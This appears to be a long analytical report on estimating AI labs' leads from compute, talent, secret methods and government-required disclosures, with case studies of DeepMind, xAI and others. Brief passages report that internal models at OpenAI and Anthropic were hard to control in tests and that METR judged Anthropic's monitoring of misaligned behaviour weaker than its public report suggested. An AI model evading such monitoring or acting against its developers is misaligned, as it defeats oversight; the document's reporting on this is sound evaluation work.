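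DeepMind wasn't short of compute. It was using an estimated 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, second only to OpenAI. The Week's *Google* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, though not all of it on DeepMind.

Google's scores that summer are weaker evidence of a talent crisis than they first appear. On 7 June its best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was four points behind the leader, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). By August, FutureSearch found Google's best models about 15 points behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro had not changed, but rivals had released better models and Artificial Analysis seems to have revised its index. In June the model scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was also unchanged, and by August it was roughly five points below it. The revision apparently suited GPT-5.4 better, perhaps because Gemini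 models were weak at tasks in which a model acts by itself.

Google then released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users on 30 September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it an index score of 53, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same version of the index. On Terminal Bench 4, a test of computer tasks, Google's score rose by 53 percentage points to 57%. However, Argon uses 62,000 tokens for an average task, compared with 27,000 for Astra, so part of its score may come from using more computing when answering.

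#### Why departures take time to show

Argon came out a little over three months after Shazeer and Jumper left DeepMind, and about seven weeks after Dean's group left. That is too soon for their absence to have had much effect. If the main training run takes three months, and further training and safety tests take another two, DeepMind would have settled most of Argon's design by the end of April, when all of them still worked there.

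Their ideas would also shape models after Argon. If an idea typically takes six months to go from a first experiment into a flagship model's design, the first Gemini without any of Shazeer's recent ideas would appear about 11 months after he left, in May 2027. The first without the August group's would appear in July. The real delays could be quite different, but Meta's experience suggests that these estimates aren't wildly wrong. Its new team took about nine months to produce its first model and 15 to come close to the leading models. Counted from June 2026, those intervals end in March and September 2027.

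The effect of losing researchers may take longer to show than the effect of hiring them, because a lab keeps its code and trained models when people leave. But some work reaches customers quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with a better version after seven days, so a gap in a post-training team could show within weeks. The loss might also appear as a late release instead of a low score, so an analyst should record release dates as well as scores.

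The delay also applies to the labs that gained people. OpenAI rose to second place in November, only five months after Shazeer left Google, so its rise is weak evidence that hiring him helped. Jumper may never have much effect on this sort of index. His best-known work is on proteins, and Anthropic hadn't announced his role when *The AI talent war just escalated* (Lacsina, 2026) reported the move. He was also planning to take a break before starting.

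#### What DeepMind says improved Gemini

DeepMind has offered two explanations for its recovery. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October DeepMind credited Argon's above-trend score on the company's own capability index to more compute and organisational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also includes the finding that AI had not significantly sped up DeepMind's research as a whole. But *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 models. AI might have improved the models without making the whole research process faster, or its contribution might have grown after Argon. A company that has just lost its chief scientist also has a reason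 to tell investors that its progress doesn't depend on researchers who might leave.

"Organisational investment" is vague enough to include people. Moving AlphaFold researchers to Gemini, for example, would add talent to the company's language model work without increasing its headcount. If the company partly meant this, its explanation is weaker evidence for compute than it seems.

Falling behind may also cause researchers to leave. Some DeepMind staff told Nolan that frustration with Google's position in the AI race had contributed to the departures. A lab that was already doing badly could continue to do badly after losing researchers, even if the loss made no difference. Google also may not have lost all the benefit of Dean's work, because Alphabet invested in his start-up.

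For now, this case favours compute very slightly, since DeepMind's October explanation mentions compute and nothing has visibly gone wrong. The case could become much more informative in 2027.

### xAI's compute and its missing founders

Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, including the researchers Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba. Epoch AI estimates that the company, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, had 620,000 H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025. That was the least of the five labs in its estimates and about half of Anthropic's total, although xAI is often cited as a lab with huge amounts of compute and disappointing models.

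For its size, xAI did fairly well after the founders left. In June its Grok 4.3 was twelfth on the index, eight points behind the leader. On 5 August its successor, Grok 4.5, scored 54. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) describes this as a tie with Meta for third place among American labs. Google, with about two and a half times as much compute, ranked lower then.

Elon Musk said on 10 November that xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. The admission is believable because he has an incentive to praise his own product. He also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, or by early February 2027 at the latest. Opus 5.5 reached the top of the index on 22 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Articles* page, so if Musk is right, xAI will have been about four months behind.

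The difference in compute could explain most of that lag. Anthropic had 1.9 times as much, and if effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, a lab with equally good methods needs nearly three months to close that gap. If Grok 5 doesn't match Opus 5.5 until July, the lag will be closer to ten months, and the difference in compute will explain less than a third of it.

A longer lag at xAI wouldn't prove that losing its founders caused it. By the same reasoning as at DeepMind, the February departures would affect xAI's models through late 2026 and into 2027, but buying the wrong data or making poor decisions about training runs may also have contributed to a lag. xAI would be expected to trail Anthropic whether it was short of compute or had lost talent, so its position does little to show which is responsible. Grok didn't obviously fall further behind in the months after half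 of the founders left, which slightly weakens the case for talent as a source of lead.

### Start-ups led by famous researchers

Start-ups should be a better test, because some have celebrated researchers and much less compute than the leading labs. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025, and several former colleagues joined her. Its first model, Inkling, came out more than a year later, on 15 July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026).

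Inkling scored 41, compared with about 60 for the best model, but that was still the highest score for an open-weight model from an American company. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) puts it three points above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Nvidia has no trouble getting chips. Inkling's developers can also fairly object to a comparison with the best models, because Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines is concentrating on models that customers can adapt and isn't trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks.

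OpenAI released GPT-4.5 well over a year before Inkling and, by a rough estimate, probably used between 24 and 116 times as much compute for it. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token. If the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the usual formula gives about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Thinking Machines also used text from other companies' open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. Evidently it still needed this text despite its founders' experience at OpenAI, although a team may use another model's outputs simply because they are cheap. Moonshot, also a young company, came much closer to the frontier with Kimi K3 in the same month than Thinking Machines did.

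The team's record isn't a clean test of talent either, because several prominent people, including Andrew Tulloch, who went to Meta, left before Inkling appeared. But Inkling is still modest evidence for compute as a source of lead. A group with recent inside knowledge of OpenAI's methods had more than a year to use it and produced a model well behind the leaders. That is hard to explain if a few people can take a frontier lab's advantage with them when they leave.

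Safe Superintelligence is much harder to judge. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A company that follows such a plan gives outsiders no models to test in the meantime, and the lack of releases is equally consistent with a breakthrough and with a failure. Investors' willingness to fund it reflects their opinion of Sutskever rather than the lab's results. Meta hired the lab's former chief executive, Daniel Gross, in 2025, so if his skills mattered, they may be contributing to Muse instead.

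### DeepSeek's team from Chinese universities and companies

DeepSeek hasn't had a dramatic change of staff, but it is a useful comparison because its fairly small team, trained largely in China, came close to matching OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, apparently with much less compute.

That result counts against the idea that only people from the leading American labs know how to build such models. It also counts somewhat against compute as the explanation for the lead, though Amodei points out that costs were already falling quickly. Someone who thinks talent explains the lead can reasonably credit R1 to an unusually good team.

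Later events are harder to explain on that view, because DeepSeek's rivals overtook it even though it seems to have lost few researchers. On 7 June 2026 its V4 Pro was thirteenth on the index at 51.5, ten points behind the leader. Three other Chinese companies, Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi, had higher-scoring models. In August an updated V4 Pro scored just one point more than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison (2026) called "truly astonishing" in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. DeepSeek's model has 1.7 trillion parameters, about 63 times as many as Alibaba's.

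Parameter count doesn't measure training compute, and Alibaba may have trained its small model on the outputs of a much larger one. DeepSeek may also have fallen behind because it couldn't get enough chips or because it chose to focus on making models cheap to run. Still, DeepSeek succeeded early and several rivals then caught up, some of them using its published methods. This is moderate evidence that methods spread quickly. It is weaker evidence about secret methods, because DeepSeek published so much.

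### Why five cases cannot settle it

Only three of the five cases can be used so far, because DeepMind's result isn't in and DeepSeek had no large change of staff to test. Of those three, only Meta's clearly fits the view that talent matters. Even if all three fit, there would be a one in eight chance of that happening by luck, assuming staff changes had no effect and each lab was equally likely to rise or fall against its rivals afterwards. With all five cases, the chance would be about 3% (1/32).

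The five cases also aren't a random sample. Journalists write about labs that hire or lose famous people, and analysts remember the ones whose fortunes changed soon afterwards. A lab that lost an obscure but essential engineer wouldn't be on the list. The cases aren't independent either, because Meta's gain was partly a loss for Thinking Machines and DeepMind, and all the labs compete for places on the same index.

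A lab's staff and compute also tend to rise and fall together. Meta gained both, so we can't tell from its rise which mattered more. Labs that have plenty of one but are losing or short of the other are more informative. Thinking Machines is one, but its compute is uncertain and its aims differ from those of the frontier labs. DeepMind could be a much better example, since it lost several of its most senior researchers in a single summer while Google was spending more than ever on data centres.

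An analyst who wants to use DeepMind as a test should write down a prediction before the 2027 models arrive, preferably as a number of months behind the leader rather than an index score, because Artificial Analysis will probably revise its index again. The analyst should compare Gemini with Meta's models as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Shazeer and Jumper may have improved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by then, so Google could fall further behind those labs even if it had lost nothing it couldn't replace. Meta hired neither of them.

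## Using what governments can make labs disclose

Labs decide what to publish, and outsiders can test only the models that labs release, but governments can demand more. The European Commission can now ask a lab how it trained a model, and California officials receive confidential summaries of the risks from models that labs use internally. However, legislators wrote these rules to protect the public from dangerous AI, and an official who read every required document might still not know how far ahead a lab is.

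### What each government can require

| Rule | What labs disclose | To whom, and when | What they can keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training methods, data, compute, risk assessments and serious incidents | The Commission, partly on request | Most of it from the public, but little from the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, risk assessments and incidents | The public at release; the state every three months and within 15 days of an incident | Trade secrets in published documents |
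| New York's RAISE Act, due to start on 1 January 2027 | Safety plans and incidents | The public; the state within 72 hours of an incident | Trade secrets in published documents |
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Large training runs, safety test results and computing clusters | The Commerce Department, regularly | Training methods |
| US order of June 2026 | Access to top models | The federal government, up to 30 days before release | Anything, since the order is voluntary |

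Of these, only the EU's AI Act lets officials demand training methods. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation on how it trained the model, including the main design choices, the data and the compute. Most of the leading labs have signed a voluntary code of practice that includes a standard Model Documentation Form. On the form, a lab gives a general description of the training stages and techniques, so it could answer honestly without revealing the few lines of code behind its advantage. The lab keeps the form and gives the relevant parts to the European Commission's AI Office on request, while the public gets only a summary of the training data.

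The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting documents, evaluating models and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. According to The Next Web, the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request. The European Commission's *Article 92* says it can also appoint independent experts and request access to a model's source code to check compliance or investigate serious risks, but not simply to find out which lab is ahead.

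A company generally can't refuse a request on the grounds that the answer is a trade secret, but the Commission has to keep the answer confidential. An analyst who works for the Commission could therefore learn about methods that outside analysts never hear of.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. A company can redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The EU's equivalent disclosures go to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out.

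The large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office must let only staff who need the summaries see them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic has recently spent on computing and infrastructure every 15 minutes.

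New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives labs less time to report incidents. A federal law could override both states' laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have displaced a lot of state law.

The federal government used to be told more about how companies trained their models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including runs still in progress, along with safety test results and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order created a voluntary system in which the government can examine top models before release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the system, so outsiders can't tell what officials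 have seen or which companies took part.

### Models and methods the rules miss

Most of these duties begin when a lab releases a model or trains one with more than a set amount of compute. But a lab's lead could come from a model it never releases or from a method that reduces the compute it needs. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that the far stronger models OpenAI and Anthropic hold internally had been hard to control in tests. If the companies keep such models for their own researchers, rules that start at release will never apply to those models.

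It is unclear how far EU law reaches such models. According to a European Commission FAQ, a provider has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is working on will rank among the most advanced, which could be months before release. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and the AI Act exempts research and development before that point. A lab could argue that the rules don't cover a model it never plans to sell, even if it sells others.

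California's law comes closest to covering unreleased models, but the summaries it requires cover danger rather than capability. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A lab with a well-guarded internal model a year ahead of everyone else's and a lab using an ordinary model with ordinary safeguards could both truthfully report a low risk.

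The delay between summaries is also a problem. If a lab starts using a new model the day after sending its summary, the state may not learn about it for three months. OpenAI's public head start with reasoning models lasted only about four months.

Reports on internal use can still reveal something about a lead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 as of 15 July. Axios described a much larger gap, but it was comparing internal models with public ones, and its report came four months later.

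Compute thresholds can miss the labs with the best methods. If a lab discovers a method that makes training three times as efficient, it can use 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model as good as one that would normally take 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which puts the model below California's threshold. This could plausibly happen to a flagship model, since GPT-4.5 may have taken as few as 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and GPT-5 took fewer than GPT-4.5. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a lab would need a much larger gain in efficiency to avoid its stricter rules.

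California's threshold counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. It doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model, so a distilled model could also stay below the limit.

Incident reports reveal little about leaks of methods. In California, the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, and the theft of a training method isn't listed. A lack of incident reports is therefore not evidence that a lab has kept its methods secret.

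### What outside reviewers learned from private reports

METR has been able to compare what Anthropic tells the public with what Anthropic knows internally. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the full version of the August report. They agreed with Anthropic that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

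Differences between the public and private versions matter more for judging a lead when they concern the speed of research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report.

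The public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but a reader might easily have imagined 1.3. In a year, a lab makes 15.6 months of ordinary progress at 1.3 times the old pace and almost 24 months at 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models from July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

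In both reviews, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. This is a reason to suspect that public risk reports understate how fast a lab is progressing, though two comparisons at one company are too few to calculate a correction.

METR did much more than read a report for its later assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic also began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team. Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis, though it could still redact confidential details from the November assessment.

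Anthropic agreed to all of this voluntarily, and it could offer less access next year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so other labs are at least willing to let outsiders examine how they use AI agents internally. But if only one lab allows a deep investigation of its speed, an analyst can't compare that speed with other labs'.

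### Stock-market filings and whistleblowers

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about important risks. In its filing, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for research dramatically accelerated by AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. After reading METR's public assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

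Investors can sue over misleading statements, so a company has a strong reason to be careful in its filing. But the threat of a lawsuit also encourages lawyers to list every conceivable risk, and a risk that "may" occur could be likely or remote. The filing's audited figures, such as Anthropic's staff and computing costs, are better evidence. Labs that haven't listed their shares, including OpenAI, don't have to publish such figures. Even a listed company can leave out its training methods, and investors would probably prefer that it did.

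Employees know more than any filing reveals. California's SB 53 protects those who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. It covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, though other workers have some protection under older state law. An engineer on the pretraining team who knows only that the lab has a threefold advantage in efficiency has no danger or violation to report.

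Federal trade-secret law also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist or an outside analyst how large a lab's lead is. Labs do enforce confidentiality. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

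### OpenAI's and Anthropic's perplexity figures

In late 2026 two labs published perplexity figures that no government had required. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted labs to agree on limits that they wouldn't cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

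OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. OpenAI's graph also includes an unreleased model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of the calculation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that this model has a clear advantage over GPT-6.2. That supports Axios's report that OpenAI has something better than it sells, though the measurements cover only the first stage of training.

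Perplexity does not capture improvements made after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on capability to GPT-4o's 127. An analyst who relied on perplexity would have missed OpenAI's reasoning methods, its best-known secret of the period.

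Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The two curves show how fast each lab's pretraining has improved, but not which lab is ahead, because Anthropic can't have tested its models on OpenAI's private code.

The labs' losses per token might not be comparable, even on the same text, because the labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one lab's system splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, which makes the first model look better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

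With a shared test, a gap in loss could be converted into a lead in months. If one lab's loss is 0.05 lower than another's, and the frontier improves by 0.156 a year, the first lab is about four months ahead in pretraining. At the older rate of 0.022 a year, the same gap would mean a lead of more than two years. OpenAI's sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden acceleration might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but an error in the measured rate would greatly change the estimated lead.

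A limit on perplexity could also make leads harder to see. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that labs would keep discovering methods the limit prevented them from using. Two labs could then have equally good models while one had a much larger stock of unshared methods. If someone relaxed the limit, that lab could pull ahead very quickly.

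### Objections to compulsory disclosure

The most serious objection is that governments don't reliably keep secrets. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the emails of the US commerce secretary, whose department was later supposed to receive companies' reports on their training runs. An agency that collected methods from five labs would also be a better target than any one lab, since a single theft could expose the methods of all five.

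In the earlier example, a secret known to 50 people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a year, had a 5% chance of leaking that year. Adding 20 equally careful officials raises that to about 7%. If each official instead has a one-in-a-hundred chance of revealing it, the total rises to 22%. A government can reduce this risk by examining methods at the lab or by collecting only results. California mostly avoids the risk because its officials don't receive the methods. The EU has a harder choice, because inspecting source code helps it check what a company says about a model but could also expose the company's methods.

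Disclosure duties may also encourage vagueness, because an exact figure may help a company's rivals and expose it to a lawsuit if the figure is wrong, while a claim of "significant" progress does neither. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. A regulator could ask for a number, a range and the method of calculation instead of a general judgement. METR's figure of 1.97 was more informative than "not yet by a factor of 2", and it revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

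Officials may also lack the expertise to understand what they receive. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Measuring leads may take far fewer people. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about 28 weeks of work for one person. Doing the same at five labs every quarter would take roughly 12 full-time staff.

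Those 12 people would be hard to find because labs can offer them far more money, but the Commission can appoint outside experts. Experts can't always determine what the evidence means, though. After its long investigation, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

### Revealing a lead without revealing the method

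To find out which lab is ahead, a government mostly needs results, which it can get without learning the lab's methods. The simplest design is to require every lab to run a private test each month on its best internal model, even if it doesn't plan to release that model. If one lab reaches a certain score in March and the next reaches it in August, the first lab was five months ahead. An independent organisation could hold the questions and publish only the size of the gap.

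Labs could cheat by submitting a weaker model or by making a strong one look weak. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones, which would again expose the methods. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for measuring perplexity. Capturing the gains from reinforcement learning would still require a separate test of finished models.

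A regulator could learn more about the source of a lead by collecting each model's training compute figure as well as its score. If one lab reaches a score with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and another needs 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the first used its compute three times as efficiently. This is the developer effect that Mertens and colleagues had to estimate from unreliable public figures. The labs would also have to report the compute used to train any teacher models, or gains from distillation would look like gains from a better training method. The regulator could publish a broad range, such as two to four times, so that rivals couldn't track each improvement.

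Rivals would learn even from a broad range that there was something to find, and they might search harder. Embedded evaluators can avoid this by giving their findings only to the government, but then everyone else has to trust them. A committee of evaluators from several organisations would be harder for one lab to influence, although each extra person who sees the evidence slightly increases the chance of a leak.

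A different approach would measure how long secrets last. When a lab develops an important method, it could write a description and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that is calculated from the text but reveals nothing useful about it. Two years later the lab would publish the description, and anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that the lab had the method on the earlier date. Analysts could then compare that date with the date when a rival first described or registered the same idea.

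Most AI methods with known dates stayed unique for less than two years, so a lab would usually give up little by disclosing a method after two years. It could lose more if the method would have stayed unique for longer. For example, OpenAI's mistaken scaling rule stood for 26 months, so a lab that had privately found the correction at the start would have had to reveal it two months early. Unless the law defined "important", labs would also choose which methods to register, and they would have a strong incentive to leave out the ones they expected to keep secret longest.

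## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Compute estimates are in H100-equivalents, developer effects are in log-odds, and hiring data are in number of people. To combine them into one estimate, an analyst first has to convert them all into months of lead.

### Turning an advantage into months

RAND's figures imply that effective compute at the frontier grows about fifteenfold a year, fivefold from hardware and spending and threefold from better methods. If a lab has *k* times a rival's effective compute, its lead in months is

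12 × log(*k*) / log(*g*)

where *g* is the rival's yearly growth, in this case 15. A twofold compute advantage is then worth about 3 months, a 1.7-fold advantage in methods about 2.4, and a tenfold compute gap about 10. Advantages multiply, so their months add. A lab with twice the compute and methods 1.7 times as efficient is 5.4 months ahead.

The formula uses the rival's growth rate because the rival is the one catching up. If the leader speeds up, it will be further ahead next year, but the rival will take just as long to reach the leader's current level.

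The data from Mertens and colleagues offer a rough check on the threefold figure for methods. Between their first and last periods, shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so that is roughly 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for methods and data together is tenfold a year. With fivefold growth in compute, that makes *g* 50, and a twofold advantage is worth only 2.1 months. If methods double each year, *g* is 10 and the same advantage is worth 3.6 months.

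Test scores offer a second way to estimate a lead in months. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a two-point gap equals about 1.7 months of progress. This rate also changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so the same gap used to represent nearly twice as much time.

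Small gaps are also hard to trust. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 points in September 2026 and 166 in October, probably because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive. That two-point change is as large as many of the leads an analyst would want to measure.

### A worked comparison

Suppose two hypothetical labs, A and B, use the same share of their chips for research and training. A is estimated to have twice as much compute as B, but B has better methods and is gaining staff.

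If the two compute estimates are about as uncertain as Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, and their errors are independent, the true ratio could be from 1.25 to 3.2. A's lead from compute is therefore 1 to 5 months, with a central estimate of 3.1 months.

For methods, the analyst estimates a developer effect and finds that B uses compute 1.7 times as efficiently as A, with a range from 1 (no advantage) to 3. That is worth 2.4 months to B, with a range from 0 to 4.9. Subtracting B's central estimate from A's leaves A ahead by 0.7 months, about three weeks.

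This figure should exclude the new staff because they have had little time to affect B's current models. Meta's new team took nine months to produce its first model. A forecast can include them. If B now has three unshared methods, each of which makes it 1.2 times as efficient, and the new staff help it find 20% more, B will eventually have 3.6 methods. The additional 0.6 is worth another half a month and cuts A's lead to about a week.

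The table shows A's lead when one input changes and the others stay at their central values. Negative numbers mean that B is ahead.

| Input | Central value | Range | A's lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's compute relative to B's | 2 times | 1.25 to 3.2 times | −1.4 to 2.8 |
| B's advantage in methods | 1.7 times | 3 times to none | −1.8 to 3.1 |
| Extra discoveries from B's new staff (forecast) | 20% | 50% to none | −0.5 to 0.7 |
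| Yearly growth in effective compute | 15 times | 50 to 10 times | 0.5 to 0.8 |

The answer is most sensitive to the estimate of B's methods, and almost as sensitive to the compute ratio. The growth rate hardly matters here because the two advantages nearly cancel. But if A had both advantages, its lead would range from 3.8 to 6.4 months depending on the growth rate.

If the errors in compute and methods are independent, they combine to about 3.2 months either way, so the current estimate runs from B being 2.5 months ahead to A being 3.9 months ahead. The analyst can't tell which lab leads, but neither is likely to be six months ahead. Using compute alone, the analyst would have concluded with some confidence that A leads.

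Much of the uncertainty about methods comes from how long secrets last. If a lab's own discoveries triple its efficiency each year and its rivals discover nothing it doesn't already have, each month that its methods stay secret adds about 0.4 months to its lead (log 3 / log 15). The lead is shorter than the period of secrecy because a rival catches up mostly through its growing compute. By this rule, the estimates of 4 and 14 months of secrecy for reasoning models imply leads of 1.6 and 5.7 months. Better evidence on how long secrets last would narrow the estimate more than a slightly better count of either lab's staff.

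The analyst can then compare the estimate with test scores. If A's best model is two points ahead on Epoch AI's index, that implies a lead of 1.7 months, which is consistent with the estimate. If B's best model is eight points ahead, or about seven months, the analyst has probably missed something, such as a large cluster of chips or a model trained on A's outputs.

This check is sometimes inconclusive, as it is for Google DeepMind and Anthropic. At the end of 2025 DeepMind had an estimated 1.3 times as much compute as Anthropic, which should have put it a little over a month ahead. But according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon only tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out about a month earlier, and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Anthropic's methods or DeepMind's mistakes would then have to explain a difference of more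 than two months. However, the uncertainty in the two compute estimates amounts to about 2.6 months either way, so compute alone may explain the results.

### Counting one cause twice

Compute attracts talented researchers, those researchers develop methods, and all three raise benchmark scores. Epoch AI thinks the labs with the most compute probably also have the best researchers.

Multiplying estimates that overlap overstates a lab's lead. Suppose a secret training recipe makes a lab 1.7 times as efficient, which gives it a lead of 2.4 months. An analyst estimates a developer effect of 1.7, a separate factor of 1.7 for the lab's unshared methods, and a further factor of 1.3 because the lab pays well and few people leave. Multiplying the three gives 3.8, or a lead of nearly six months. But the first two factors measure the effect of the same recipe, and the third mostly reflects the people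 who wrote it.

It is safer to treat the developer effect as everything that compute doesn't explain. Evidence about secrets and staff can help the analyst decide what the effect consists of and how long it will last. If there is no usable developer effect, the analyst can build an estimate up from unshared methods, but shouldn't multiply the two estimates together. Hiring belongs in the forecast, and only to the extent that it will change how quickly the lab finds new methods.

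The developer effect is estimated from benchmark scores, so a good score from one of the models used in the estimate doesn't independently confirm it. A result on a new private test is better evidence.

Overlaps also affect the range. The worked comparison assumed that errors in compute and methods were independent, but they aren't if the analyst calculated B's efficiency from the same chip count used to estimate its compute. Underestimating B's compute then makes B look more efficient than it is. The two errors partly cancel in the total, but the analyst will be wrong about where B's strength comes from.

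### How much research AI now does

All these conversions depend on labs improving at similar, fairly steady rates. AI that does research could make those rates diverge or fluctuate, and the labs disagree about how much it already has.

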